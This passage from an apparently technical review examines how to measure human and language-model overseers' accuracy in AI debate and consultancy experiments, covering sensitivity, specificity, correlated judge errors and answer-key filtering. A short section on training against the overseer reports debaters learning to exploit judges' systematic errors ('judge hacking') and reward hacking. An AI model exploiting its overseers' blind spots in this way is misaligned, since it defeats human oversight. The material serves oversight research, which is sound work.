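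Debate did better than consultancy in this experiment. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also gave language-model judges the beliefs and backgrounds of the human participants. These judges were right in 77.3% of debates when the debaters knew nothing about them and 78.5% when the debaters were told about them, so the information did not visibly reduce accuracy. But the debaters were ordinary GPT-4o models that had not been trained to use this information.

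An AI that isn't trying to mislead overseers can mislead them just as easily. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned a GPT-3.5 chatbot and could change their answers. They knew the chatbot was usually right but not always. When the researchers asked it the same questions directly beforehand, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

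With the chatbot's help, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its original answer. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had originally got wrong, a specificity of 38%. The overall score implies a sensitivity of about 82%. Both figures are close to those for the COVID-19 consultancies, where the experimenters had told the AI which side to take. The 38% overstates how well participants resisted arguments for a wrong answer, because in 20 of those 72 conversations the chatbot ended up supporting the right one.

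Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the difference was not statistically significant in the planned analysis. In an exploratory analysis, those who had read the arguments were more accurate than the others on the questions the chatbot had got wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

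Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues and found that participants who had exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer the MMLU questions correctly. One explanation is that successful participants answered from memory when they could and otherwise deferred to the assistant. This strategy works only while the overseers know things the AI doesn't and the AI is usually right about the rest. Accuracy achieved this way would not carry over to a more knowledgeable or less honest AI.

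Carro and colleagues arranged for about half their judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy was almost unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply about 92 judges in debate and 80 in consultancy, which puts the two groups' final scores only a little over one standard error apart, so the improvement within the debate group is better evidence than the comparison between the groups.

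With language-model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this could be chance (p = 0.068). Both judges faced the same debaters, so an estimate made with one overseer may not apply to another.

The judge's error rates also depend on the critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and a second model, the critic, says whether it agrees. For three of five combinations of models, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge endorsed by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions rejected barely changed. Specificity therefore rose with little change in sensitivity, which is what an oversight protocol should aim for. The researchers found no benefit for the other two combinations,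 in which the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked solutions less often after hearing from the critic. They suggest that this explains the lack of benefit, but treat it as a hypothesis because it rests on five combinations.

### Training against the overseer

None of these experiments trained an AI against the overseers who then judged it. Carro and colleagues briefly describe recent work that comes closer. Voudouris and others (2026) showed that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, a failure called judge hacking, and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Wells and others (2026) trained debaters with a weaker language model as the judge. Accuracy on math problems rose, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Kenton and others (2026) found that debate training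 led to less reward hacking (earning a high score in unintended ways) than standard training on AI feedback.

These results are compatible because training can raise average accuracy while teaching the debater to exploit a particular weakness in the judge. The average will still look good as long as the weakness affects few questions. An estimate made before training could miss the weakness completely, because the untrained debater rarely exploited it.

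Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and juries of language models. Weighting votes by confidence raised the human juries' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining language-model judges significantly improved accuracy. The debaters had not trained against either kind of jury, so it is unclear whether a jury would be as accurate against an AI that had.

### Hostile patients and hostile raters

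People try to defeat some medical tests. Some athletes hide their use of banned drugs, and some patients feign illness to get compensation. Suppose a drug test catches 90% of users who take no precautions and 30% of those who do. If one user in five takes precautions, the test's sensitivity is 78%. If all of them do, it falls to 30%, even though the test is the same. A study of volunteers who took the drug openly would have measured 90%. To measure how well the test detects people who are evading it, researchers need participants who know how it works and are trying to evade it.

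Doping tests are a closer parallel to oversight than ordinary diagnosis is, but they understate the problem. An athlete gets few attempts to evade a test and may learn little from each, while a model in training can make thousands of attempts and receive a score for every one. The parallel also omits the effect on true claims. Precautions against detection change the results only of athletes who dope, whereas an overseer who becomes more suspicious of a persuasive AI will also reject more of its true claims.

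Crowdsourcing researchers have models of hostile participants, but the hostile participants in these models are raters. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) assumes that honest raters follow Dawid and Skene's model and do better than chance. Adversaries may answer however they like and cooperate with one another, but they don't see the honest raters' answers.

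Their method starts from how often each pair of raters agrees. The honest raters' agreement rates must fit a restricted pattern, because each rater's error table determines how often that rater agrees with everyone else. The method separates a group that fits this pattern from the rest. Identifying which group is honest then requires outside information, either one trusted rater or the assumption that most raters are honest. With a trusted rater, the method can work even when adversaries outnumber the honest raters. For questions with K possible answers, it needs more than K² honest raters, so at least five for true-or-false claims and 17 for four-option questions.

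A persuasive debater falls outside this model. It casts no vote, so there is no hostile rater to remove. The overseers are honest people who believed a false argument, and if the debater persuades most of them, their answers will fit the pattern for honest raters. Traganitis and Giannakis also assume that, given the true answers, adversaries' responses are independent of honest raters' responses, but a debater tries to influence what honest raters say. Their method would be useful if some raters were themselves suspect, such as language models that might favour the debater. The trusted rater could then be an expert who had labelled the questions without reading any debates.

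### Measuring accuracy against a changing AI

The simplest adaptation is to report sensitivity and specificity separately for each debater or consultant, and to describe the AI as part of the test. The description should give the model's version, how the developers made it persuasive, whether it chose which side to argue, and what information it had about the overseer.

Separate estimates need more data, but the expert's error rate only has to be estimated once. If experts label the questions before any arguments exist, and experimenters assign questions to debaters at random, the expert's accuracy should be the same for every debater. With one expert and two interchangeable overseers, each debater adds two agreement rates and only one unknown, the overseers' accuracy against that debater. Two debaters give four agreement rates for three unknowns, so the analyst can also check whether the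 model fits. Unlike a Hui-Walter design, this design lets the overseers' error rates differ between debaters.

Estimates also go out of date as the AI changes, so experimenters would have to repeat them after each round of training. They could reuse the experts' labels, as long as the questions weren't used in training, but would need overseers who hadn't seen the questions. Even with a perfect answer key, they would need about 385 dishonest consultancies before training and another 385 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 60% to 50%. Michael and colleagues had about 48 with human consultants.

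Some warning is available without any expert labels. Because random assignment makes half the consultants right, the formula for the win rate sets a limit:

specificity ≤ 2 × (1 − win rate)

If overseers accept 74% of a consultant's positions, their specificity can't be higher than 52%. In the COVID-19 experiment, overseers accepted 73%, so their specificity could be at most 54%, and it was measured at 37%. A rising win rate during training is therefore an easily measured sign that specificity may be falling. This sign doesn't work for debates between copies of the same model, because each copy wins half the time however often the overseers are wrong.

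A more cautious approach is to report the lowest accuracy over a set of debaters instead of the average. In consultancy, the same approach would report the lowest accuracy over different rates of the AI being right. Those rates set the weights when sensitivity and specificity are averaged into overall accuracy, so accuracy cannot fall below the lower of the two. Scored by that lower value, the judges in the 2023 experiment would get 60% with human consultants and 74% with GPT-4.

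The lowest of several estimates is biased downwards, because it is partly the result of bad luck. If overseers were 80% accurate against each of five debaters, and experimenters tested each debater on 100 questions, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 75%. Experimenters can avoid this bias by using half the questions to find the most damaging debater and the other half to measure the overseers' accuracy against it.

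The choice of debaters matters more than this bias. Testing five similar models, all fine-tuned for honesty, provides little information about the worst case. A more demanding set would include a debater trained specifically to defend wrong answers to these overseers. Michael and colleagues similarly call for putting debaters under more pressure to find winning dishonest strategies. Even if the lowest accuracy across the set is measured well, it is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a debater outside the set may be more persuasive.

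## Can language-model judges supply the missing raters?

Even the simplest latent class model needs three raters, and an experiment with one expert label and one overseer verdict per question has only two. A language model can supply a third verdict on every question at very little cost, and other models can supply a fourth and a fifth. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven models on a single graphics processor. By comparison, Michael and colleagues' debate experiment with human judges had 413 sessions.

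Verdicts from language models help only if the models' errors are independent of the human overseer's and of each other's. A model trained on human writing may share the overseer's misconceptions, and two models trained on similar text may share misconceptions with each other.

### A judge that shares the overseer's mistakes

In the running example, the expert is right 90% of the time, the overseer 80% and the language-model judge 75%. If their errors are independent, the overseer and the judge agree on 65% of questions and are both wrong on 5%. If the overseer and the judge instead tend to choose the same wrong answers, so that both are wrong on 8.75% of questions, their individual accuracies stay the same but they agree on 72.5% of questions. The correlation between the overseer being right and the judge being right is then about 0.22.

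For the overseer and the judge, c (twice the agreement rate minus 1) rises from 0.30 to 0.45. The three-rater formula for the overseer then gives 0.48 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.54. Its square root is 0.73, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 87%.

| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when overseer and judge share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 90% | 83% |
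| Overseer | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| Language-model judge | 75% | 75% | 81% |

The formula now ranks the overseer above the expert. An experimenter who believed this might overrule the expert's labels. Scoring the overseer directly against those labels would have given 74%, so the correction replaces a six-point underestimate with a seven-point overestimate.

The reversal requires even less dependence than this. The formula ranks the expert above the overseer only if the expert agrees more often than the overseer does with the judge, who is the least accurate of the three raters. The expert and the judge agree on 70% of questions, so the order reverses once the overseer and the judge agree on more than 70%, which happens at a correlation of 0.14.

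More judges don't help if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose an experimenter adds five copies of the judge, and the copies always give the same verdict. A latent class model that assumes raters err independently fits these data best by treating the copies' verdict as the truth. It then estimates each rater's accuracy as the rate at which that rater agrees with the judge, which is 100% for the judge itself, 70% for the expert and 65% for the overseer.

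### How often models make the same mistakes

Real judges are similar, though not exact copies. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) expect judges' errors to be correlated because models share training data, architectures and prompts. They cite two 2025 conference papers in support: *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* by Goel and others, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim and others.

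In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) analysed the labels that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 gave to 1,000 responses in a dataset on toxic language. Experts had also decided the correct label for each response. Multiplying the models' published error rates gives the share of responses that all three would get wrong if their errors were independent.

| | Expected if errors were independent | Observed |
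|---|---|---|
| All three call a non-toxic response toxic | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| All three miss a toxic response | 4.5% | 14.2% |

That is about 15 unanimous false alarms among the 350 non-toxic responses, where one would be expected if errors were independent. Some of these responses may have been hard to classify, but a model that assumes independence would give wrong estimates whatever the cause.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the models may have learned the outcomes in training, but the correlation was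 still 0.78 after removing the 154 questions where this seemed likely.

This 0.77 can't be compared with the 0.22 in the running example. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for every model, which is enough to make errors correlate. Suppose half the questions resolve as "yes" and two models answer every one with 50%, plus or minus about ten points of independent random noise. Their forecasts are uncorrelated, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.96. To measure how often models are wrong together, researchers would have to compare their errors separately for each outcome, as in the toxicity figures.

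Spiro also compared the models' biases with those of Metaculus forecasters across five subject areas. Before the release of ChatGPT, the two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that models inherited human biases from their training data. If so, a judge could share an overseer's mistakes without reading anything the overseer had read. But the evidence is weak, because it rests on five data points, the shared outcomes inflate this correlation too, and the correlation after ChatGPT's release was −0.28.

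### Repeated verdicts from one model

The easiest way to get more verdicts is to ask the same model again, since its verdicts vary at random. Zhang and Martinez tested how much this adds. They used seven models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged 250 answers to reasoning questions ten times under each of three prompts. Humans had labeled which answers were correct.

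Verdicts on the same answer were strongly correlated, even among answers with the same true label. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on one item, the number of independent verdicts that N repeats are worth is:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

On the 150 items split evenly between right and wrong answers, ρ lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Adding more repeats barely helps, because the effective number of independent verdicts cannot exceed 1/ρ. For the model with the least correlated verdicts under the standard prompt, going from ten repeats to twenty raised the effective number from 1.81 to 1.89.

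Zhang and Martinez propose a beta-binomial latent class model to allow for this correlation:

1. Each item has its own probability that the judge will accept it.
2. For true items, these probabilities vary around the judge's sensitivity. For false items, they vary around its false-positive rate.
3. The value of ρ sets how widely they vary. At 0, all true items have the same probability, as in the standard model. At 1, the judge always accepts an item or always rejects it.
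4. Once an item's probability is fixed, the repeated verdicts are independent.

An analyst fits four unknowns (prevalence, sensitivity, specificity and ρ) to the number of times the judge accepted each item. Four repeats give four free frequencies, but that isn't always enough. Zhang and Martinez give an example in which two very different judges produce identical data:

| | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | ρ |
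|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50% | 90% | 85% | 0.50 |
| Another solution | 25% | 95% | 62% | 0.71 |

With five repeats, the solution is unique for almost all values.

They fitted both models in 42 settings, one for each combination of judge, prompt and question set. The standard model's 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the value calculated from the human labels. The beta-binomial intervals contained it 90% of the time on the evenly split items and 57% of the time on a harder set. But on the evenly split items, they averaged 53 percentage points wide, compared with 4 for the standard model. The beta-binomial model is mainly useful for showing that the repeats provide little information about the judge's accuracy.

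The model also remains biased when the correlation (ρ) is high. In simulations with a false-positive rate of 15% and a false-negative rate of 10%, it underestimated their sum by 10 points at ρ = 0.75 and by 19 points at ρ = 0.90, even with ten repeats. Under the standard prompt, six of the seven real judges had a ρ above 0.7.

If the judge read the overseer's debate, any misleading quotation in it would appear in all ten repeats. This would probably push ρ closer to 1, where no number of repeats can determine the error rates. Running a new debate for each repeat would vary the arguments and might lower ρ. In either case, the model describes only the correlation among one judge's verdicts. It has no term for mistakes the judge shares with the overseer, which caused the reversal in the running example.

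### Couplings between judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues start from several different judges and model the dependence between each pair. They borrow the Ising model from physics, where it describes how neighbouring magnetic particles tend to line up. For a claim whose truth is fixed, the probability of a set of verdicts is proportional to:

exp( Σ h_j × x_j + Σ W_jk × x_j × x_k )

Here x_j is 1 if judge j accepts the claim and 0 if not. The value h_j sets how readily judge j accepts, and it differs between true and false claims. The coupling W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to accept together and negative if one tends to reject what the other accepts. The second sum runs over all pairs of judges. If every coupling is zero, the judges are conditionally independent.

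In the simpler version, the couplings are the same for true and false claims. The best guess about a claim is then a weighted vote, as it is under independence, but with the cut-off adjusted for the dependence. In the fuller version, the couplings differ between true and false claims, so whether a particular pair of judges agrees is also evidence about the claim.

Their three-judge example shows how large the effect can be. Half the claims are true, and judges 1 and 3 are built alike and usually agree:

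| | Accepts true claims | Accepts false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 28% | 92% |
| Judge 2 | 38% | 3% |
| Judge 3 | 25% | 98% |

Suppose judge 1 rejects a claim and judges 2 and 3 accept it. An analyst who assumed that the judges err independently would multiply the rates in the table and get a 97% probability that the claim is true. The correct probability is 4%. This combination of verdicts is rare for any claim, because judges 1 and 3 seldom disagree, but it is 25 times as common for false claims as for true ones. The example is artificial, since judges 1 and 3 are wrong far more often than right, but it shows that knowing every judge's exact error rates is not enough to calculate the probability that a claim is true.

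Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges may not help. In their construction, every judge is better than chance, but on some true claims nearly all of them vote the wrong way together. A rule that assumes the judges are independent misclassifies those claims however many judges vote.

They then tested the models with six judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. The table shows how often each method recovered the correct label.

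| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains are useful, but an oversight experiment needs estimates of each judge's error rates, and recovering labels is a different task. The fits also used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items. With six judges, the fuller version has 43 unknowns, far too many to estimate from 100 questions.

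The simpler version is enough for debates with randomly ordered answers. Swapping the answers turns every "A" into a "B" but doesn't change the pattern of agreement, so the couplings must be the same whichever answer is correct.

If the judges read the same debate as the overseer, the model would need a coupling between the overseer and every judge. A coupling keeps one value across all questions, but the share of readers misled by a debate can range from none to almost all. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that an Ising model closely approximates the effect of a common influence when that influence is weak. Their result doesn't cover a very persuasive debate, which would be a strong influence.

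### Ranking protocols without measuring them

Experimenters sometimes care less about an overseer's exact accuracy than about which of several protocols is best. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask in *LLMs Judging LLMs* when imperfect judges can rank AI systems without trusted labels. Their answer depends on how many different scores the judge can give.

Suppose a judge marks each answer as right or wrong and has the same error rates for every system. As the share of answers that really are right rises from 0 to 1, the share marked right moves in a straight line from the judge's false-positive rate to its sensitivity. The better system is always closer to the sensitivity end, so a single judge that does better than chance can rank the systems correctly even if the analyst doesn't know either rate. Vossler and colleagues show that two judges and four systems are enough when judges may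 favour their own answers.

This breaks down with three scores. The possible score distributions now form a triangle, the simplest case of what mathematicians call a simplex, and the judge's unknown error rates determine where each system lies relative to the true scores. Consider two systems whose answers a judge marks as wrong (1 point), partly right (2) or right (3):

| | Marked wrong | Marked partly right | Marked right | Average if the judge makes no errors | Average if the judge marks half of partly right answers as wrong |
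|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 40% | 30% | 30% | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| System Y | 45% | 10% | 45% | 2.0 | 2.1 |

System Y is better if the judge makes no errors, and system X is better if the judge is harsh on partly right answers. Even unlimited scores would not be enough to tell which case is true, although the judge treats both systems alike.

For two-answer debates, an experimenter could compare protocols by how often the overseer agrees with a judge that answers the same questions alone. Suppose overseers are right 80% of the time under protocol P and 76% under protocol Q, and the judge is right 75% of the time and makes errors independently of the overseers. The overseers then agree with the judge on 65% of questions under P and 63% under Q. P still scores higher, but the gap is two percentage points instead of four.

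If the judge also reads the debates, its errors can depend on the protocol. A correlation of only 0.11 between the overseer's and the judge's errors under Q would raise their agreement to 67%, which would put Q ahead of P. A protocol can then rank higher because its arguments mislead both people and models. A judge that hasn't read the debates can also rank the protocols in the wrong order if one of them helps mainly on questions that are hard for the judge.

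Vossler and colleagues expect their assumption of constant error rates to fail to some degree, so they built a Bayesian model that lets a judge's error rates differ between systems. An analyst gradually loosens the assumption and checks whether the ranking changes. The ranking hardly changed on three of five benchmarks. Its correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77 on MMLU Pro and to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems with three possible scores.

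The researchers chose Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini as the main judges because they were imperfect. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the statistical model's 95% intervals contained a system's true rank 89% of the time, compared with 56% for ordinary bootstrap intervals, which account only for sampling error. The two methods' estimated rankings were about equally accurate.

### Ranges instead of single estimates

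Chen and colleagues drop the independence assumption completely. Without further information, a panel's verdicts are then compatible with any share of true items from 0 to 100%, because the judges could have produced the same pattern of verdicts for true and false items. Assuming that judges accept true items at least as often as false ones doesn't help, because they could still accept both equally often.

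Trusted labels on a separate sample make the range narrower. Suppose they show that a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, and that the judge accepts a share m of the new items. If the true share is θ, the judge accepts at least a × θ of the items and rejects at least b × (1 − θ). Rearranging these gives:

1 − (1 − m)/b ≤ θ ≤ m/a

In the toxicity data, GPT-4 called 56.2% of responses toxic, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%. The range for the share of toxic responses is 50% to 71%, and the experts' figure was 65%. Allowing for sampling error in GPT-4's error rates widens the range to 47% to 74%. Adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 didn't narrow the range, because GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three. Recording only how many models voted "toxic", not which ones, widened the original range to 35% to 73%.

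These bounds are for prevalence, but an analyst could adapt them to the overseer's accuracy by treating "the overseer's verdict is right" as the hidden fact. The judge accepts a verdict when it agrees with it. In the running example with independent errors, the judge agrees with the overseer on 65% of questions and is right 75% of the time, whether or not the overseer is right. The overseer's accuracy must then be between 53% and 87%. A judge that was right 90% of the time would narrow this range to between 71% and 82%.

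The range needs no assumption about how errors are related, but it needs error rates that apply to the overseer's verdicts. Suppose experimenters measured the judge's 75% on questions without debates, then let it read persuasive debates. The overseers are right 60% of the time, and the judge now endorses 90% of their right verdicts and 80% of their wrong ones. The judge and overseers agree on 86% of questions, and the old error rates give a range of 81% to 100%, which excludes the true value of 60%. Error rates measured on the debates themselves would give a range of 30% to 96%, which includes the true value but is too wide to be of much use.

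### Choosing the added raters

All four methods work better with judges who haven't read the debate. A language model can easily meet this condition by answering the question before the debate begins. But a model that knows no more than the overseer will often be wrong about the hard questions, and may make the same mistakes as the overseer.

One of Zhang and Martinez's prompts withheld the reference answer, so the judge had to solve the problem itself. With that prompt, all seven models accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones on the harder question set. That set contained only about 24 correct answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a latent class model that assumes its judges beat chance would take such verdicts and label the wrong answers right and the right answers wrong.

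Giving the judge the source text makes it more accurate and gives it different reasons for being wrong. The source would be the story that only the debaters could read in the QuALITY experiments, and the journal articles behind the key for the COVID-19 claims. The table repeats the running example with a judge that is right 90% of the time because it has the source. In every row, the correlation between the two raters who share errors is 0.22.

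| Judge | Shares errors with | Estimate for the expert (true value 90%) | Estimate for the overseer (true value 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate | Overseer | 83% | 87% |
| 90% accurate | Overseer | 86% | 83% |
| 90% accurate | Expert | 92% | 78% |

The more accurate judge leaves the expert ahead of the overseer and cuts the error in the overseer's estimate from seven points to three. A judge with the source is more likely to share errors with the expert, who has read the same text and may misunderstand the same passage. That case, shown in the last row, is the least harmful of the three for the overseer's estimate. When all errors are independent, the more accurate judge also reduces the standard error of the overseer's estimate with 100 questions from 5.8 percentage points to 4.6.

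Experimenters should also choose judges from different developers and avoid the debaters' model family. Vossler and colleagues likewise exclude judges from scoring their own family, because models tend to prefer their own answers. One verdict from each of several models is likely to be more useful than ten from one model. But models from different developers can still make similar mistakes. The highest error correlation in Spiro's study, 0.82, was between GPT-4o and Claude.

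Experimenters therefore need trusted labels to check that the judge's errors are independent of the overseer's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22 between the two sets of errors, they would need about 170 questions with known answers. With that many questions, they could measure the overseer's accuracy directly, without a judge, with a standard error of about three percentage points.

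## What is lost when only questions that experts agree on are kept?

Experimenters can drop the questions on which experts disagree instead of measuring how often experts are wrong. The debate experiments on QuALITY removed these questions before overseers saw any. The remaining answer key has fewer mistakes, but a protocol may help overseers more or less on the remaining questions than on the dropped ones.

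Medical researchers have a related problem called partial verification bias. It arises when only some patients receive the reference standard and the index test result influences which ones do.

### The Begg-Greenes correction

A surgeon is more likely to take a biopsy from a patient whose scan looks abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients:

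| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Cancers expected if everyone had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the 115 biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal for 35 of the 60 patients without cancer, a specificity of 58%. Both figures are misleading because three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans.

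Begg and Greenes proposed a simple correction, which assumes that patients without a biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result. This assumption gives the last column of the table. The corrected sensitivity is 57% (67 out of 117) and the corrected specificity is 91% (350 out of 383), whereas before the correction the scan had seemed good at finding cancer and poor at ruling it out.

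The correction works only if the decision to verify depends on recorded results, such as the scan result, and is otherwise unrelated to the disease. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to three screening tests by applying it separately to each combination of results. An analyst can therefore account for several influences on the decision, provided they were recorded.

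*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) evaluated a breast tumour test that examines cells drawn out with a needle. Doctors ordered a full tissue examination if this test, the clinical examination or the imaging looked suspicious. Of 771 tumours with a negative needle test, 139 had the tissue examination, which found cancer in 24, or 17%. The Begg-Greenes correction applied that 17% to the other 632 without accounting for the clinical examination or imaging, and lowered the needle test's sensitivity from 97.0% to 86.3%.

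But doctors had followed 472 of those 632 tumours with later imaging and found only one cancer. Follow-up imaging is less reliable than a tissue examination, but it would have had to miss about 80 cancers for the 17% to be right. More likely, doctors had sent the most suspicious tumours for examination, so the corrected sensitivity is too low.

### When false negatives are few

Even when its condition holds, the correction can be very imprecise. In the table above, each of the five cancers found after a normal scan stands for ten in the whole group. If the biopsies had found two instead of five, which could easily happen by chance, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. With one it would have been 87%, and with none 100%.

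Cronin and Vickers then simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured the test's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher on the test than a randomly chosen healthy one. The true AUC was 0.75. When only 10% of people received the reference standard, mostly those with high test scores, the corrected estimates were right on average, but 95% of them fell between 0.58 and 0.86. When everyone received it, the range was 0.73 to 0.77. The corrected estimates were about as precise as those from a study of about 100 people who all received the reference standard.

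Verifying more people helps only if it uncovers more false negatives. In a variant that verified 60% of people but almost nobody with a low score, the estimates still ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. Verifying only 10% of people, spread more evenly across the scores, narrowed the range to 0.68 to 0.82.

Real studies have the same weakness. In the prostate screening study that Day and colleagues analysed, 221 of 403 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of those 221 had a biopsy, and he was chosen because software had flagged a lesion on his scan, not at random. Day and colleagues pass on the advice to verify a random sample of people who test negative.

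An oversight experiment would have this problem in the same form as medical studies if experts reviewed only the AI answers that overseers had accepted. Nobody would then know how many good answers the overseers had rejected. If experts also reviewed a random sample of the rejected answers, the experiment would meet the condition for the Begg-Greenes correction, because whether an answer was checked would depend only on the overseers' recorded verdicts and chance.

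### How the QuALITY filter works

The questions in the QuALITY debates were selected differently. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, hired writers to compose four-option questions about long texts and had two groups of readers check each one. Five readers had 45 seconds to skim or search the text and answer. Another three or five read the whole text without a time limit, answered, and said whether the question was clear. The keyed answer was the majority choice of the untimed readers and the writer, but the writer's vote could not break a tie.

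Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most untimed readers called ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620. They classified a question as hard if most readers with a time limit got it wrong, and about half were hard.

Michael and colleagues used only hard questions about science-fiction stories, and kept a question only if every untimed reader had chosen the keyed answer and a sentence or two of the story wasn't enough to answer it. Khan and colleagues were stricter, also requiring that every untimed reader call the question clear and that the writer's own answer match the key.

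Because the untimed readers' votes largely determined the key, requiring all of them to be right is almost the same as requiring them all to agree. Their accuracy on the remaining questions is 100% by construction, so it does not measure how often such readers make mistakes.

The readers also had a financial reason to agree. Pang and colleagues paid a 50-cent bonus for each question on which a reader matched the majority on both the answer and whether the question was clear. The bonus encouraged careful reading, but a reader who suspected a trick could also earn more by choosing the answer others would probably choose. The researchers removed readers whose accuracy fell below 75% in any round, which makes agreement among the rest more likely.

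### Two filters with different effects

Requiring the untimed readers to agree removes many mistakes from the answer key, along with questions that have no clear answer. It also removes questions that have a right answer but are hard even for someone who has read the story. Diagnostic researchers do something similar when they leave out patients whose results are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that this can leave only people who clearly have the disease or clearly don't, and so overstate the test's accuracy.

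Requiring most hurried readers to fail has the opposite effect, since it removes questions that anyone can answer after a quick search. It can also raise the share of questions whose keyed answer is wrong. If the key is wrong, hurried readers who find the right answer are counted as failing, so the question is more likely to be classified as hard and kept.

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3% of questions, and each hurried reader independently picks the correct option half the time and each of the three other options a sixth of the time. About 96% of the wrongly keyed questions would then pass as hard, compared with 50% of the others. Wrongly keyed questions would make up 5.6% of those that pass, up from 3% of the original set.

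Pang and colleagues' own check is consistent with the key being wrong more often on hard questions. Three new readers answered each of 367 questions, and their majority vote matched the key on 97.0% of the easy questions but only 89.1% of the hard ones. Some of that gap must come from the new readers finding the hard questions harder, and the check can't separate this from errors in the key. Requiring the untimed readers to be unanimous would remove many of the wrong keys, but not those where they all chose the same wrong answer.

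Together, the two filters select questions that are clear on a careful reading but easy to get wrong in a hurry. These questions may suit debate unusually well, because an honest debater can quote the passages that a hurried reader would miss. Quotations may settle much less when careful readers disagree about what the whole story means.

The two QuALITY debate experiments can't be used to test this, and their filter also varied in strictness. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 59% of the questions needed agreement among three untimed readers to be included, and the other 41% needed agreement among five.

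### Mistakes that survived the filter

Some doubtful answers remained in the answer key. Michael and colleagues put the ceiling on their judges' accuracy at about 92.5%. They based this figure on the debaters' ratings of the key, counting each question the debaters called fully ambiguous as a coin flip.

If that ceiling were exact, even a faultless judge would have lost about 12 of the 154 human debates because of the answer key. Yet the researchers tagged only about three of the 24 mistaken debates (13%) for a bad question. These figures are compatible because the tag doesn't cover questions that are merely ambiguous. Michael and colleagues point out that the true ceiling may be higher, because people can often guess which answer the question's writer intended even when they think it is wrong.

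The ratings show that unanimity among three or five readers is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who had studied the same story closely enough to argue about it doubted roughly one in eight of the answers in the answer key.

### What the filter does to a comparison

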